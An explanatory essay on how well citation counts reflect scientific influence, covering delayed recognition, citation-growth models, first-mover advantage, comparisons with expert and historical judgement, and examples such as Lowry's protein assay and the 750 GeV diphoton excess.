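Some papers are still cited decades after publication. In 1968 Robert Merton published a paper on the "Matthew effect", the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for the same contribution. Scharnhorst and Garfield (2010), in *Tracing scientific influence*, counted 741 citations to it by June 2009. It received roughly 5 to 20 citations a year for more than three decades, and the number rose markedly from 2002. Citations to papers that introduce methods can also rise for a long time, because a method takes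 years to spread. For example, yearly citations to a 1977 paper on the EM algorithm, a way of fitting statistical models to incomplete data, increased steadily (*Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, 2024).

### How rare is delayed recognition?

A few papers receive hardly any citations for years and then a large number. Scientometricians call them "sleeping beauties". People who distrust citation counts often mention them because an evaluator who counted early citations would have dismissed the work.

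Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better late than never*, searched almost 450,000 papers from 1980 for those that became highly cited late. A paper qualified if it had at most one citation in its first three years, and by 2000 had at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal. Only 60 papers qualified. When the team instead allowed at most two citations in the first five years, 16 papers qualified. One of the late successes introduced the fractional Fourier transform, a mathematical tool. Its author cited it once in 1980, and nobody else cited it until 1988.

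Most papers that gather few citations at first never gather many. Of the papers with no citations by the end of 1984, 0.3 per cent had more than 15 by 2000, compared with 25 per cent of all papers. Highly cited papers usually start gathering citations early. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Qualifying threshold of "take-off" stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas*, studied 7,927 articles from 2008 in the top 1 per cent of their field and year. Most had a tenth of their citations within two years and a quarter within four.

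Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, confirmed that extreme delays in recognition are rare. They compared the yearly citations of 5.4 million articles from 1980 to 1990 with the averages for their fields. They found 315 articles that received few citations for years before a late peak, and 2,130 that peaked early and received few citations afterward.

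These numbers depend on where researchers set the thresholds. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) avoids thresholds by giving every paper a "beauty coefficient". The calculation uses a straight line from the paper's citations in its publication year to those in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, it takes the gap between the line and the actual citations, divides it by the actual citations (or by 1 if there were none), and adds up the results. Suppose a paper has no citations in its publication year, one in each of the next nine years and ten in the tenth. The line rises by one citation a year, so the coefficient is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. A paper whose citations followed the line exactly would score 0.

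Late attention can also be brief. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) examined 15 extreme cases in physics, all papers that were rarely cited for ten years and then cited often in the next ten. For two of them, citations rose steeply and then fell quickly within the second decade.

### A model of one paper's citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tried to explain these different histories with one formula. It combines three things:

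- Cumulative advantage: papers with many citations are easier to notice, so they gain more.
- Ageing: later work absorbs a paper's ideas and its novelty fades.
- Fitness: researchers respond more strongly to some papers than to others, whatever the reason.

In its simplest form, the model is

new citations per day = λ × (c + m) × P(t)

Here c is the number of citations so far, which provides the cumulative advantage. The constant m is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set at 30. It allows a paper with no citations to get its first. P(t) is the ageing curve, which rises quickly after publication and then falls slowly, and λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers. Adding up the new citations from publication to day t gives the total:

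c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ) / σ

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. In this model, it is the share of the ageing curve that has already passed, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ determines how soon the citations arrive, and σ determines how widely they are spread over time.

For one physics paper, Wang and colleagues estimated λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. Five years is about 1,826 days, and the natural logarithm of 1,826 is 7.51. So x = (7.51 − 7.38)/1.2 = 0.11 and Φ(x) = 0.543, which gives

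c = 30 × (e^(2.87 × 0.543) − 1) ≈ 113 citations

The same calculation for other ages gives the whole curve.

| Years since publication | Share of ageing curve passed, Φ(x) | Total citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 113 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 231 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 363 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 422 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 499 |

The paper's citations peak at about 27 a year in its fourth and fifth years, then fall to about 19 in its eleventh. After five years, more than half of the ageing curve has passed, but the paper has received less than a quarter of its lifetime citations. Cumulative advantage causes this delay, because earlier citations lead to later ones.

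The lifetime total, m × (e^λ − 1), depends only on fitness. A paper with λ = 1 would end up with 51.5 citations. The paper in the example has less than three times that fitness but almost ten times as many citations. If fitness measured scientific value, citation counts would therefore greatly exaggerate the differences between papers. It may not measure value, because Wang and colleagues estimate it from the citations themselves and describe it as the community's collective response. A famous author or a fashionable topic could raise it as much as a good idea could.

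### Why the most cited papers are hard to predict

In the main test of the model, Wang and colleagues fitted it to the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s, and predicted a range for each paper's total citations 30 years after publication. The true total fell within the range for 93.5 per cent of the papers. However, most physics papers receive few citations, so a high success rate over all papers is only weak evidence that the model works for the few that are highly cited. Wang and colleagues also found that early and long-term citations correlate for most papers but not for those with the most long-term citations.

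Their model cannot predict events outside a paper's history either. For example, citations to work by the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi surged about four decades after publication, when researchers in the new field of network science began using it.

Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, tracked citations over 50 years to 4,669 papers that American Physical Society journals published between 1960 and 1968. Each paper had at least ten citations in its first five years. They sorted the papers into four classes by the shape of their citation histories, ignoring the number of citations.

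| | Number of papers | Share of 50-year citations received in first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1,686 | More than 50% |
| Class 2 | 1,654 | About 24% |
| Class 3 | 955 | 14% |
| Class 4 | 374 | 7% |

Although the classes had similar numbers of citations after two years, class 4 had the most after 50 years. About 60 per cent of its papers were then among the most cited 10 per cent of the sample. These roughly 224 papers made up nearly half of that top group, though class 4 contained only 8 per cent of the sample.

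Reia and Fontanari fitted Wang and colleagues' model to the first ten years of each paper's citation history and predicted its total citations at 50 years. The model worked well for classes 1 and 2, but its predictions for class 4 were wrong by about 40 per cent on average. For class 1, the best prediction came from assuming that the papers would receive no more citations after the first ten years.

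Early citation counts can help identify many papers that will probably remain obscure, but they are much less useful for predicting which of the papers that start well will still be cited decades later. Reia and Fontanari go too far in concluding that early counts are "essentially worthless as evaluative tools", because their sample left out the four-fifths of papers with fewer than ten early citations. Glänzel and colleagues' results suggest that a paper with no early citations rarely becomes highly cited.

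### The advantage of being first

Cumulative advantage also favours papers that appear when a topic is new. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, calculated the size of this effect with a model by Derek de Solla Price. Each new paper in the model chooses its references at random, but an earlier paper's chance of selection is proportional to its citations plus a constant, r. The content of the papers plays no part. The expected number of citations is

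r × (t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1)

where t is the paper's place in the order of publication divided by the number of papers, and α describes how unevenly citations are distributed.

Newman fitted the model to 2,407 papers on the theory of networks from 1998 to 2008, and got r = 6.38 and α = 2.28. With these values, the model predicts about 60 citations for a paper 5 per cent of the way through the sequence and about 5 for one halfway through. The early papers in the real data had a similar advantage. The first 10 per cent averaged 101 citations, the next 10 per cent averaged 26, and the latest 10 per cent averaged 0.08. The latest papers had had little time to collect citations, but the first two groups appeared close together, so time can hardly explain the fourfold difference between them.

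Newman's explanation is that the first papers on a topic have little competition. Later authors need something to cite, so they cite those papers, and cumulative advantage preserves the early lead. Newman found no such effect in research on adult neural stem cells, probably because that research grew out of an established field that already had plenty of papers to cite.

First papers may also deserve much of their credit. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) examined the paper that introduced scale-free networks, in which a few points have very many connections. That paper had 9.78 times as many citations as expected from the trend among 692 later papers on the topic. Researchers had good reason to cite it, since it started the topic. The first-mover advantage casts more doubt on the credit given to papers that came soon afterwards, as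 Sjögårde and Didegah also argued about growing topics.

To correct for timing, Newman compared each paper with others on the same topic from about the same date. He calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a paper's citations exceed the average for that group. Vaccario and colleagues later used the same kind of score for whole fields.

A 1998 paper by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz had 2,623 citations and a z-score of 7.1. A 2006 paper by Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues, on how cooperation evolves in networks, had only 63 citations but a z-score of 7.2. Newman tentatively predicted that papers like this would become influential.

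In *Prediction of highly cited papers*, Newman (2013) checked the citation counts five years later. The Ohtsuki paper had gained another 374 citations. The 50 papers with the highest z-scores, excluding any with fewer than five citations in 2008, had gained a median of 238, compared with 10 for all the papers. In 100 random control groups of 50 papers, each with the same total citations in 2008 as the top 50, the median gain averaged 15.7.

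That comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. Newman matched the groups on their total citations, not paper by paper, so a control group could reach the total with a few famous papers and many obscure ones. Its median paper would then have started with far fewer citations. Growth relative to the starting point is a fairer comparison, and the z-score still clearly succeeds on it. The median paper in the top 50 had 5.24 times as many citations in 2013 as in 2008, against 2.23 times in the control groups. But the 50 papers with the most citations in 2008 gained a median of 376, so raw counts were better at predicting which papers would gain the most, while the z-score was better at finding papers that were about to grow quickly. Newman hoped that this growth reflected originality and importance, but said that the data could not prove it.

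### Two books on continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued in his 1915 book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the theory. The South African geologist Alexander Du Toit defended it in 1937 in *Our Wandering Continents*, but the theory was not widely accepted until the 1960s.

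Garfield and Brush (1990), in *The Most-Cited Physical-Sciences Publications in the 1945-1954 Science Citation Index*, traced citations to Wegener's and Du Toit's books from 1945 to 1989. Wegener's received 387, counting all editions, and Du Toit's received 213. Neither book received more than six in any year from 1945 to 1964, and citations to both rose afterwards. Wegener's book therefore received at most 120 citations in those 20 years, and at least 267 (69 per cent) after 1964.

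An evaluator in 1964 would have seen two old books with few citations and had no reason to expect the rise. But the rise does not show that the books changed geologists' minds. Geologists might have returned to Wegener's arguments and found them convincing, or new evidence might have persuaded them, and they then cited Wegener for proposing the idea first. Either sequence could produce the same curve, so a historian would have to find out what geologists were reading before they accepted the theory.

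The low counts before 1965 are equally ambiguous. Du Toit wrote a whole book defending the theory, which suggests that Wegener strongly influenced at least one geologist, but such a book adds no more to a citation count than a passing mention does. The data also begin 30 years after Wegener's book first appeared, so they leave out its early reception.

### What a falling curve can mean

Some citation curves may have no special cause, because chance alone can produce an occasional "sleeping beauty", a paper whose citations take off only years after publication. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who cite at random. It presents two of the resulting citation histories, one that looks like an ordinary paper's and one that looks like a premature discovery's, with citations taking off after ten years.

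The reason a paper's citations fall matters more than the fall itself. Suppose three chemistry papers each receive 50 citations in their third year and 5 in their tenth. The first reported a reaction that other laboratories could not reproduce. The second introduced a catalyst, but chemists later switched to a cheaper one. The third introduced a technique that is now in every student manual, and chemists use it each week without citing the paper. All three papers have the same citation curve, but chemists still use only the third paper's contribution.

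Even the first paper may have influenced the direction of research, if failed attempts to repeat the reaction led chemists to discover something else. The second may have shown that such a catalyst was possible, and so encouraged the search for a better one.

The third paper has undergone what Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", which Scharnhorst and Garfield describe as part of a paper's usual life after its peak. Counting hidden citations can reveal some of this continued use. An analyst has to read later papers to find signs that a paper was refuted, such as failed replications, or replaced, such as comparisons with a newer method.

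## Do experts and historians choose the same papers as citation counts do?

A citation curve cannot show whether a paper mattered, so analysts also compare citation counts with the choices of people who know the field. The papers that historians, prize committees and review panels consider important are often not the most cited ones.

### Sixteen important papers in astronomy

In the 1990 essays by Garfield and Brush, the historian of science Stephen Brush compared historians' choices of astronomy papers with citation counts. He used a source book of major papers edited by Kenneth Lang and Owen Gingerich and a history of twentieth-century astronomy by Otto Struve and Velta Zebergs. He compared the 26 publications from 1935 to 1949 that both books featured with the 22 papers in astronomy journals that received the most citations between 1945 and 1954.

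Ten of the 26 papers could not have been on the citation list, because they appeared in physics journals or in general ones such as *Nature*. Of the other 16, four (25 per cent) were among the 22 most cited. Astronomers published thousands of papers in those years, so four matches are far more than chance would produce. But anyone relying on the citation list would have missed the other 12, though both histories treated them as important.

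Leaving out the ten papers probably made the agreement look worse than it was. One of them, Hans Bethe's 1939 *Physical Review* paper on how stars produce energy, had 51 citations, enough to place it near the top of the list. Another was a short article by Carl von Weizsäcker on the origin of the solar system. A longer version in an astronomy journal did make the list, and Brush writes that it should count as a match, although he doesn't include it in his total of four. Including it would give 5 out of 17, or 29 per cent.

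Citation counts were a better guide to important astronomers than to important papers. Another seven of the historians' 26 choices were by authors who had a different paper among the 22 most cited. Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar wrote several of these seven. In the 1930s he applied quantum mechanics to white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, and showed that they cannot exceed a certain mass. He won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1983, but none of the papers received more than 24 citations between 1945 and 1954, which was just short of what the list required. Two of his papers on how hydrogen ions absorb light were on the list.

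According to Brush, the importance of the white dwarf papers became clear only in the 1970s, when they helped to explain pulsars and black holes. Their low citation counts in 1954 may therefore accurately reflect how little other astronomers had used them by then.

Gingerich told Brush that he and Lang had looked at a list of the ten most cited articles in the *Astrophysical Journal* and decided that most were not important enough to reprint. Many highly cited astronomy papers supplied data that other astronomers needed, such as the colours of 1,332 stars, and a source book of great discoveries includes few papers of that kind.

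### Hindsight in the earth sciences

In the earth sciences, the most cited journal paper was also one of the most important. Carl-Gustaf Rossby and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published it in 1939, and it had 49 citations from 1945 to 1954. It explained what are now called Rossby waves, the long waves in the westerly winds that influence the weather below them, and led to a simple formula for their speed. Oceanographers later used the theory too. Brush ranks the paper among the most important original contributions of its time, although it partly rediscovered work from 1897.

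Geology gave the opposite result. None of the publications that Brush listed as most prominent in histories of plate tectonics was among the 20 most cited papers in earth science journals. The comparison is harsh, because many of the works were books or had appeared in physics journals, which the citation list did not cover. The historians also chose them after geologists had accepted that continents move. An older source book, compiled before that change of view was complete, reprinted the most cited geology paper, Ralph Grim's study of clay minerals.

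Historians' choices therefore depend on when they make them. Brush warns against judging past science by what later proved correct, and suggests using citation data to find work that mattered at the time but that later accounts leave out. Citations are useful for studying a period in this way, but they won't necessarily match a list of the papers that mattered in the end.

### Prize winners in physics, chemistry and mathematics

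Brush compared citation counts in physics and chemistry with an independent judgement, the Nobel Prizes. The first essay in Garfield and Brush covers the 52 most cited works in the physical sciences from 1945 to 1954, of which 25 were in physics, 25 in chemistry and two in mathematics. Nobel laureates wrote or co-wrote 12 of the physics works (48 per cent), and chemistry laureates wrote or co-wrote 10 of the chemistry works (40 per cent).

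These percentages look much better than the result for astronomy, but the test is easier because a match requires only that the author won a prize at some time, for any work. Of the 18 laureates on the list, eight won for research that included their highly cited papers. Others had won for earlier work, or had become highly cited for a textbook or a table of data on the same subject. Brush estimates that only about 40 per cent of the 52 works were first reports of original research. The rest mainly described methods, reviewed progress or compiled data.

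Secrecy also kept some counts low. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler's 1939 paper explaining the theory of nuclear fission had 149 citations. For the next six years, most citations to the main fission papers were in secret weapons-laboratory reports, which the database does not include.

In mathematics, Brush checked whether Fields medallists had highly cited articles. None of the six medallists from 1936 to 1954 was an author of any of the 20 most cited articles in mathematics journals, according to the second essay in Garfield and Brush. Brush concluded that the most important research in mathematics "is not highly cited" and that the most cited publications do not contain it.

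That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. An article needed 30 citations to make the list, and the most cited article by a medallist, Jean-Pierre Serre, had 27. Serre's article came out in 1951, whereas every article on the list had appeared by 1949. With the same amount of time to collect citations, it might well have qualified. The medal is also a narrow measure of importance, since so few people received it. Stefan Banach never won it, but Brush himself mentions that mathematicians generally regard Banach's 1932 book on linear operators, which had 167 citations, as important original research.

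The most cited article on the mathematics list does support part of Brush's argument. It had 109 citations and introduced Henry Mann and D. R. Whitney's statistical test for whether one set of values tends to be larger than another. Most of the citations came from biology and medicine, so they are good evidence of the test's usefulness to other scientists but very weak evidence of its effect on mathematics.

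Brush also checked the citation counts of 25 books that the mathematician Paul Halmos considered influential. The counts ranged from 0 to 420. Andrei Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* had only 23 citations.

### Asking scientists to choose

In a survey that Traag reviews, Filippo Radicchi, Alexander Weissman and Johan Bollen showed researchers pairs of papers and asked which had influenced their own work more. The answers generally correlated rather weakly with citations. But when respondents had written both papers, they more often chose the one with more citations.

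This difference has at least two explanations. Researchers know their own papers best, so their answers about them may be the most accurate. But they also tend to know which of their papers other people cite, and may have come to value those papers more.

In an earlier survey, which Brush quotes, Loet Leydesdorff and Olga Amsterdamska questioned all the authors who had cited four highly cited papers on bioenergetics, the study of how cells handle energy. They found that the cited paper's impact on the research was "often slight" and varied from case to case. Teplitskiy and colleagues similarly found in their larger survey that most citations reflected little influence.

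### Citations and British peer review

Much larger comparisons are possible in the United Kingdom, where panels of experts rate university research every few years. In the latest completed round, the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), more than 1,000 experts rated 185,594 outputs, mostly journal articles. Two experts initially scored each output for originality, significance and rigour. The final ratings run from one star, for nationally recognised work, to four stars, for "world-leading" work.

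*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared the provisional ratings of 87,739 articles from 2014 to 2018 with their citations, adjusted for field and year. The rank correlation between the two is 1 if ratings and citations put the articles in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was positive in all 34 fields but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry and relatively high in physics, biology and medicine. It was lowest in the arts and humanities, and the samples in classics and theology were too small to rule out a correlation of zero.

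Thelwall and colleagues also looked for a citation count that would guarantee quality. They found no field in which all of the 25 most cited articles had four stars, though seven fields came close. In most fields, an extremely highly cited article was likely to have a lower rating. A list of a field's most cited papers is therefore a poor substitute for a list of its best ones, even though the average rating rises with citations.

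British researchers had chosen the articles as their best, so the results might differ for ordinary papers. The comparison was also not fully independent, since 11 of the panels could consult citation data when assessors disagreed.

### Why agreement rises with grouping

Comparisons of whole departments give much higher correlations. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reviews studies of earlier British assessments. In psychology, departments' average citations correlated with their ratings at 0.91 in 1996 and 0.86 in 2001. In seven of eight biomedical fields, the 2001 correlations were between 0.57 and 0.82. In the eighth, nursing, the relationship was not statistically significant.

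Averaging over many papers reduces the effect of luck. Suppose that a paper's citation score and its rating both equal the quality of its department plus some luck, and that the luck in one has nothing to do with the luck in the other. If the correlation for single papers is r, the correlation for averages over n papers is

correlation of averages = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, the correlation rises to 0.81 for departments with 10 papers and to 0.96 for departments with 50. Real increases are smaller because papers from the same department also differ in quality.

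*Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) used this effect to challenge *The Metric Tide*, an official report on the 2014 REF. The report had found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4 between ratings and citations, and concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant" expert judgement. But it had compared single publications, whereas the REF is meant to assess institutions.

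Traag and Waltman compared each institution's share of four-star outputs with its share of papers in the top 10% by citations. The correlation was above 0.8 in physics, chemistry, clinical medicine, public health and economics. In mathematics it was only 0.39, close to the 0.35 that Thelwall and colleagues later found for single mathematics articles. The two studies used different years and indicators, but the comparison suggests that grouping papers by institution does not always make expert ratings and citations agree more closely. Averaging more papers will not help if departments differ little in quality, or if citations reflect something other than what experts value.

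Comparing totals can hide such disagreement. When Traag and Waltman compared each institution's number of four-star papers with its number of highly cited papers, the correlation in mathematics rose to 0.96. Large departments have more of both, so the two totals would rise together even if ratings and citations were otherwise unrelated.

A correlation also doesn't show how much an institution's results would change if citations replaced the experts. For a typical physics department, the share of four-star work would change by almost 3 percentage points, when about 30 per cent of all outputs had four stars. For comparison, Traag and Waltman simulated a second round of peer review with the same papers and different experts. In physics, switching to citations changed the results only slightly more than switching experts did. The REF does not publish ratings of individual papers, so they had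 to assume how much experts disagree.

These correlations don't show whether one field has more impact than another, because each panel judged only its own field and the panels' standards may differ. Traag and Waltman calculated that clinical medicine had 0.57 four-star publications for every top-10% paper, while mathematics had 1.18. The mathematics panel may have been more generous, or British mathematics may have been better than its citations suggest. The ratings are consistent with both explanations, so they don't provide an independent way to compare fields.

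### Highly cited researchers and grant winners

Funding panels choose people and projects, often before the results exist. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (Sajindra and Ó Colgáin, 2026) is a test of whether panels choose the researchers who rank highest by citations. They took papers from 2022 to 2025 whose first or corresponding author worked in Ireland, and picked the 10 per cent most cited in each of about 330 subjects. Many journals belong to several subjects, so about a quarter of the papers qualified in at least one. Each researcher's yearly score was roughly the number of these highly cited papers they had co-authored.

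They then looked up 352 winners of a major Irish grant programme, Frontiers for the Future, from 2020 to 2025. Only 32 to 36 per cent of the winners who published in a given year had any qualifying paper that year, so the median score was zero. Winners of European Research Council (ERC) grants did somewhat better. The ERC's Starting and Consolidator grants go to researchers at earlier career stages, and between a third and a half of their holders in science and engineering had a qualifying paper in a given year. Only the small group with Advanced grants had a median above zero in most years.

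By contrast, the 29 researchers with scores above 4 in 2022 had median scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 in the next three years. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin conclude that citations and peer review select substantially different people. They recommend that funders screen applicants by their citation records before experts read the proposals.

The study supports the conclusion better than the recommendation. The team chose one group for its highly cited papers and then judged both groups by their highly cited papers, which gave the first group an advantage. The score also rises with the number of papers a person co-authors, so someone who publishes one careful paper a year has few chances to raise it. Every Irish co-author gets full credit for a paper. Papers from 2025 had less than two years to gather citations before the team collected the data in September 2026.

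A better test of the panels would compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If the rejected applicants later wrote more influential papers, that would be evidence against the panels, especially if the people judging influence were not the ones counting citations.

### Who is wrong when they disagree?

Comparisons like these often use expert judgment as the standard for testing citations. Traag argues that this is unjustified because nobody can observe research quality directly. A low correlation could mean that citations, expert judgments, or both are poor evidence of quality.

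Experts disagree with one another. In Italy's national assessment, a reviewer's scores agreed with citation indicators about as well as they agreed with another reviewer's. Another study Traag mentions estimated that American health research grant proposals would each need as many as 12 reviewers for even modest reliability. The REF used two reviewers per output at first. Each expert had to score about 370 outputs in roughly a year, and Thelwall and colleagues note that some subjects had no specialist on the panel. The NeurIPS reviewing experiment found similar inconsistency among reviewers of AI papers.

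Random disagreement tends to cancel out in large groups, so it matters less there, but bias does not cancel out. In the 2014 REF, experts rated physics at Oxford and Queen Mary higher than citations would suggest, and physics at St Andrews, Portsmouth and Aberystwyth lower. Perhaps the experts saw merits that citations don't measure, or were impressed by a famous name. Experiments that hide authors' identities from reviewers suggest that the reputations of authors and their institutions affect judgements.

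Publicity also affects citations. Traag describes a study that used a three-month period when *The New York Times* was not published but its editors still selected stories. Medical papers that the newspaper covered in normal times received 73 per cent more citations. The papers selected during those three months let researchers separate the effect of publicity from the editors' skill at choosing good papers.

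If experts and citing authors both favour famous people and places, the correlation between experts' judgements and citations will overstate how well either one measures quality. The same problem arises with journals. Several studies found that the correlation almost disappeared when they compared papers only with others in the same journal. Journals may sort papers well enough to leave little difference in quality within them, or experts and citing authors may both take the journal's name as a sign of quality. Traag's work on preprints suggests that a prestigious journal increases a paper's citations, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

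Historians have also neglected some scientists whose influence shows in citation counts. Brush asked a small, informal group of chemists to name the most important chemist of the twentieth century, and they all chose Linus Pauling. His book on the chemical bond was also the most cited work in the physical sciences from 1945 to 1954, with 571 citations. But a bibliography of the history of science for 1976 to 1985 listed only five items on him, against 234 on Albert Einstein. Histories of mathematics gave little space to Nathan Jacobson, although his highly cited papers of 1945 made major advances in abstract algebra.

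When experts choose a highly cited paper for reasons other than its citation count, that is fairly strong evidence that the paper changed its field. Rossby's paper is a good example, because historians can describe how meteorologists used it. When experts' choices and citation counts differ, someone has to read the later research to find out why.

### What evaluators are asked to do

Three statements recommend limits on how evaluators use such numbers. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) recommends that they stop using journal impact factors to judge research, because papers in the same journal vary so much. The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research evaluation published in *Nature* in 2015, recommends using indicators to support expert judgement and allowing for differences between fields. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA)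 built on both in its 2022 agreement, whose signatories commit to basing assessment mainly on peer review, supported by responsible use of numbers.

According to Thelwall and colleagues, Italy's research assessment used to classify an article as high quality automatically if it had enough citations and its journal had enough citations per paper. Their own results count against this rule, because no level of citations guaranteed the top rating in any field.

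The evidence is less clear for large groups. Traag and Waltman think that citations could offer an alternative to peer review of institutions in physics, clinical medicine and public health, where the two agree quite well. That would save a lot of work, but *The Metric Tide* also warned that metrics can create bad incentives, and correlations from past assessments can't rule that out. Institutions also tend to pass their targets down to their staff. British universities already hold mock REFs to find researchers who could improve their results, sometimes with serious consequences for those researchers' careers. An indicator accurate enough for a physics department could easily end up being used to decide one physicist's future, even though it is much less accurate for individuals.

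## Which highly cited papers did little to change their fields?

When experts' view of a paper's influence doesn't match its citation count, later research can show what the paper was cited for, what researchers did differently because of it, and whether the change lasted.

A paper can be correct without changing what other scientists plan to do, and a false result can redirect a field for years if they plan their work around it. Citation rates differ so much between fields that no single citation threshold suits every case.

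### A protein test with 300,000 citations

Biochemists often need to know how much protein a solution contains. In the 1940s the American biochemist Oliver Lowry worked out a simple, sensitive test. Biochemists treat the protein with copper and add the Folin phenol reagent, which binds to the protein and gradually turns from yellow to blue. The colour shows how much protein is present.

Lowry and three colleagues published the test in 1951, and their article became the most cited in science. *The Most Highly Cited Paper in Publishing History* (Kresge, Simoni and Hill, 2005) reports that it had 275,669 citations by January 2004. A decade later it had 305,148, according to Avacta's *The most cited paper in science was written by a protein chemist* (2014). If the two counts are comparable, the article was still gaining about 2,700 citations a year more than 50 years after publication.

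Most citations of Lowry's paper on measuring protein come from researchers who used its method and cited it in their methods sections, whatever their studies were about. The method made a lasting change to laboratory practice.

The article itself contributed less than the test did. Lowry had already been giving the procedure to anyone who asked. Kresge and colleagues report that he wrote it up at the urging of the biochemist Earl Sutherland, who was tired of referring to "an unpublished method of Lowry". Like the SHELX article, it gave people who already used a tool something to cite. The chemistry was not new either. *Protein Measurement with the Folin Phenol Reagent* (Lowry, Rosebrough and colleagues, 1951) traces the idea to a 1922 proposal and lists several later versions, including ones for blood serum and insulin. It also notes that the reagent had "not found great favor for general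 biochemical purposes".

Bibliometricians use Lowry's article as an example of "non-justified extremely high citations", according to *Reference publication year spectroscopy (RPYS) of Eugene Garfield's publications*. Lowry himself said, "I really know it is not a great paper", though he enjoyed the response to it.

That verdict is fair if citations are supposed to measure discovery, but it is little help in judging how much slower biochemistry would have been without the test. Marion Bradford didn't publish the quicker dye test that many laboratories adopted instead until 1976. In the 25 years between the two tests, a laboratory without Lowry's procedure would have had to use something less convenient, and might not have attempted some experiments on very small samples. We can't tell from the citation count whether biochemists asked different questions because of the test.

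### Do tools change what a field can study?

Some highly cited papers that describe tools clearly do change their fields. In 1955 Richard Havel and two colleagues described how to separate lipoproteins, the particles that carry cholesterol and other fats in the blood, by spinning samples at very high speed in an ultracentrifuge. Their article has 8,913 citations in Web of Science, more than any other in the history of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI). *How the JCI's most-cited paper sparked the field of lipoprotein research* credits it with starting a new area of medicine. The journal published this tribute for its own centenary, so it may overstate the paper's influence, but the claim is plausible because it is much easier to find out what one kind of lipoprotein does once a laboratory can separate it from the others.

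In 2025 *Nature*'s news team listed the 25 most cited papers published since 2000, ranked by median citation count across five databases. Most of these also describe methods or software, as Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* points out. The second-ranked paper, for example, is a 2001 guide to analysing data on gene activity. None of the 25 reports the breakthroughs behind mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing or the detection of gravitational waves.

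Particle physics has a similar pattern. In the 2016 list of most cited papers from INSPIRE (2017), the field's main literature database, three theoretical papers in the top twenty were about a proposed link between gravity and quantum theory, and the other theoretical papers there were all resources for simulating particle collisions.

Citation counts depend partly on how many people can use a paper. Any laboratory that measures gene activity might cite the 2001 guide, but few people outside physics and astronomy have a reason to cite the discovery of gravitational waves. The discovery paper came out in February 2016 and had 500 citations by July, which is extremely fast for physics, but it has still been cited less than the guide, which describes a routine procedure that biologists use all over the world.

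The paper at the top of *Nature*'s list shows why dismissing tools would be a mistake. In it, four researchers at Microsoft Research Asia describe "deep residual learning", a way to train neural networks with very many layers. Earlier networks often performed worse when designers added layers, because the learning signal weakened as it passed through them. The team added shortcuts that carry information past some layers. The paper's citation count ranges from 103,756 to 254,074, depending on the database (Bela, *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*).

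The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and other large language models, ranked seventh, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. These two papers changed how researchers worked, and the changes lasted for years, whereas some other AI methods gathered many citations and then fell out of use. What people went on to build shows the papers' influence, and the citation counts add little to that evidence.

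Two other papers on the list probably changed their fields less. A 2015 review of deep learning, in 16th place, mainly summarised earlier work by its authors and others. The PRISMA 2020 statement updated guidelines for reporting systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and assess all the research on a question. Researchers cite the statement to show that they followed the guidelines. Without the update, many would probably have followed and cited the previous version.

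### Five hundred papers about a statistical fluctuation

On 15 December 2015, ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, announced seeing slightly more pairs of photons than expected at a mass of about 750 gigaelectronvolts. The excess could have come from a new particle six times as heavy as the Higgs boson, or from chance. In the ATLAS data, the probability of chance producing such a large excess at that mass was about 1 in 10,000. But the physicists had searched a wide range of masses, and the probability of a similar excess somewhere in that range was a few per cent.

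Theorists immediately began trying to explain the signal. *Lost in Math* (2019), a review of the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's book of the same name, reports that ten papers appeared the next day and 500 within eight months, some of which received 300 citations. In *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, the CMS Collaboration (2016) then reported that the excess near 750 GeV did not appear in new data, about four times as much as it had collected in 2015.

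The theory papers were impressive by citations per publication. INSPIRE calculated that they had an h-index of 92, which means that 92 of them had at least 92 citations each, or at least 8,464 in total. Even divided among 500 papers, that is an average of at least 16.9 citations per paper after about a year.

Many of these citations came from other papers in the same burst. *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess* (Strumia, 2016), a review of the topic, cited 369 papers (references 2 to 370) in a single bracket to show that the signal had attracted interest. If each of 400 papers cited all the earlier ones, they would average about 200 citations each, even if no paper outside the topic cited them.

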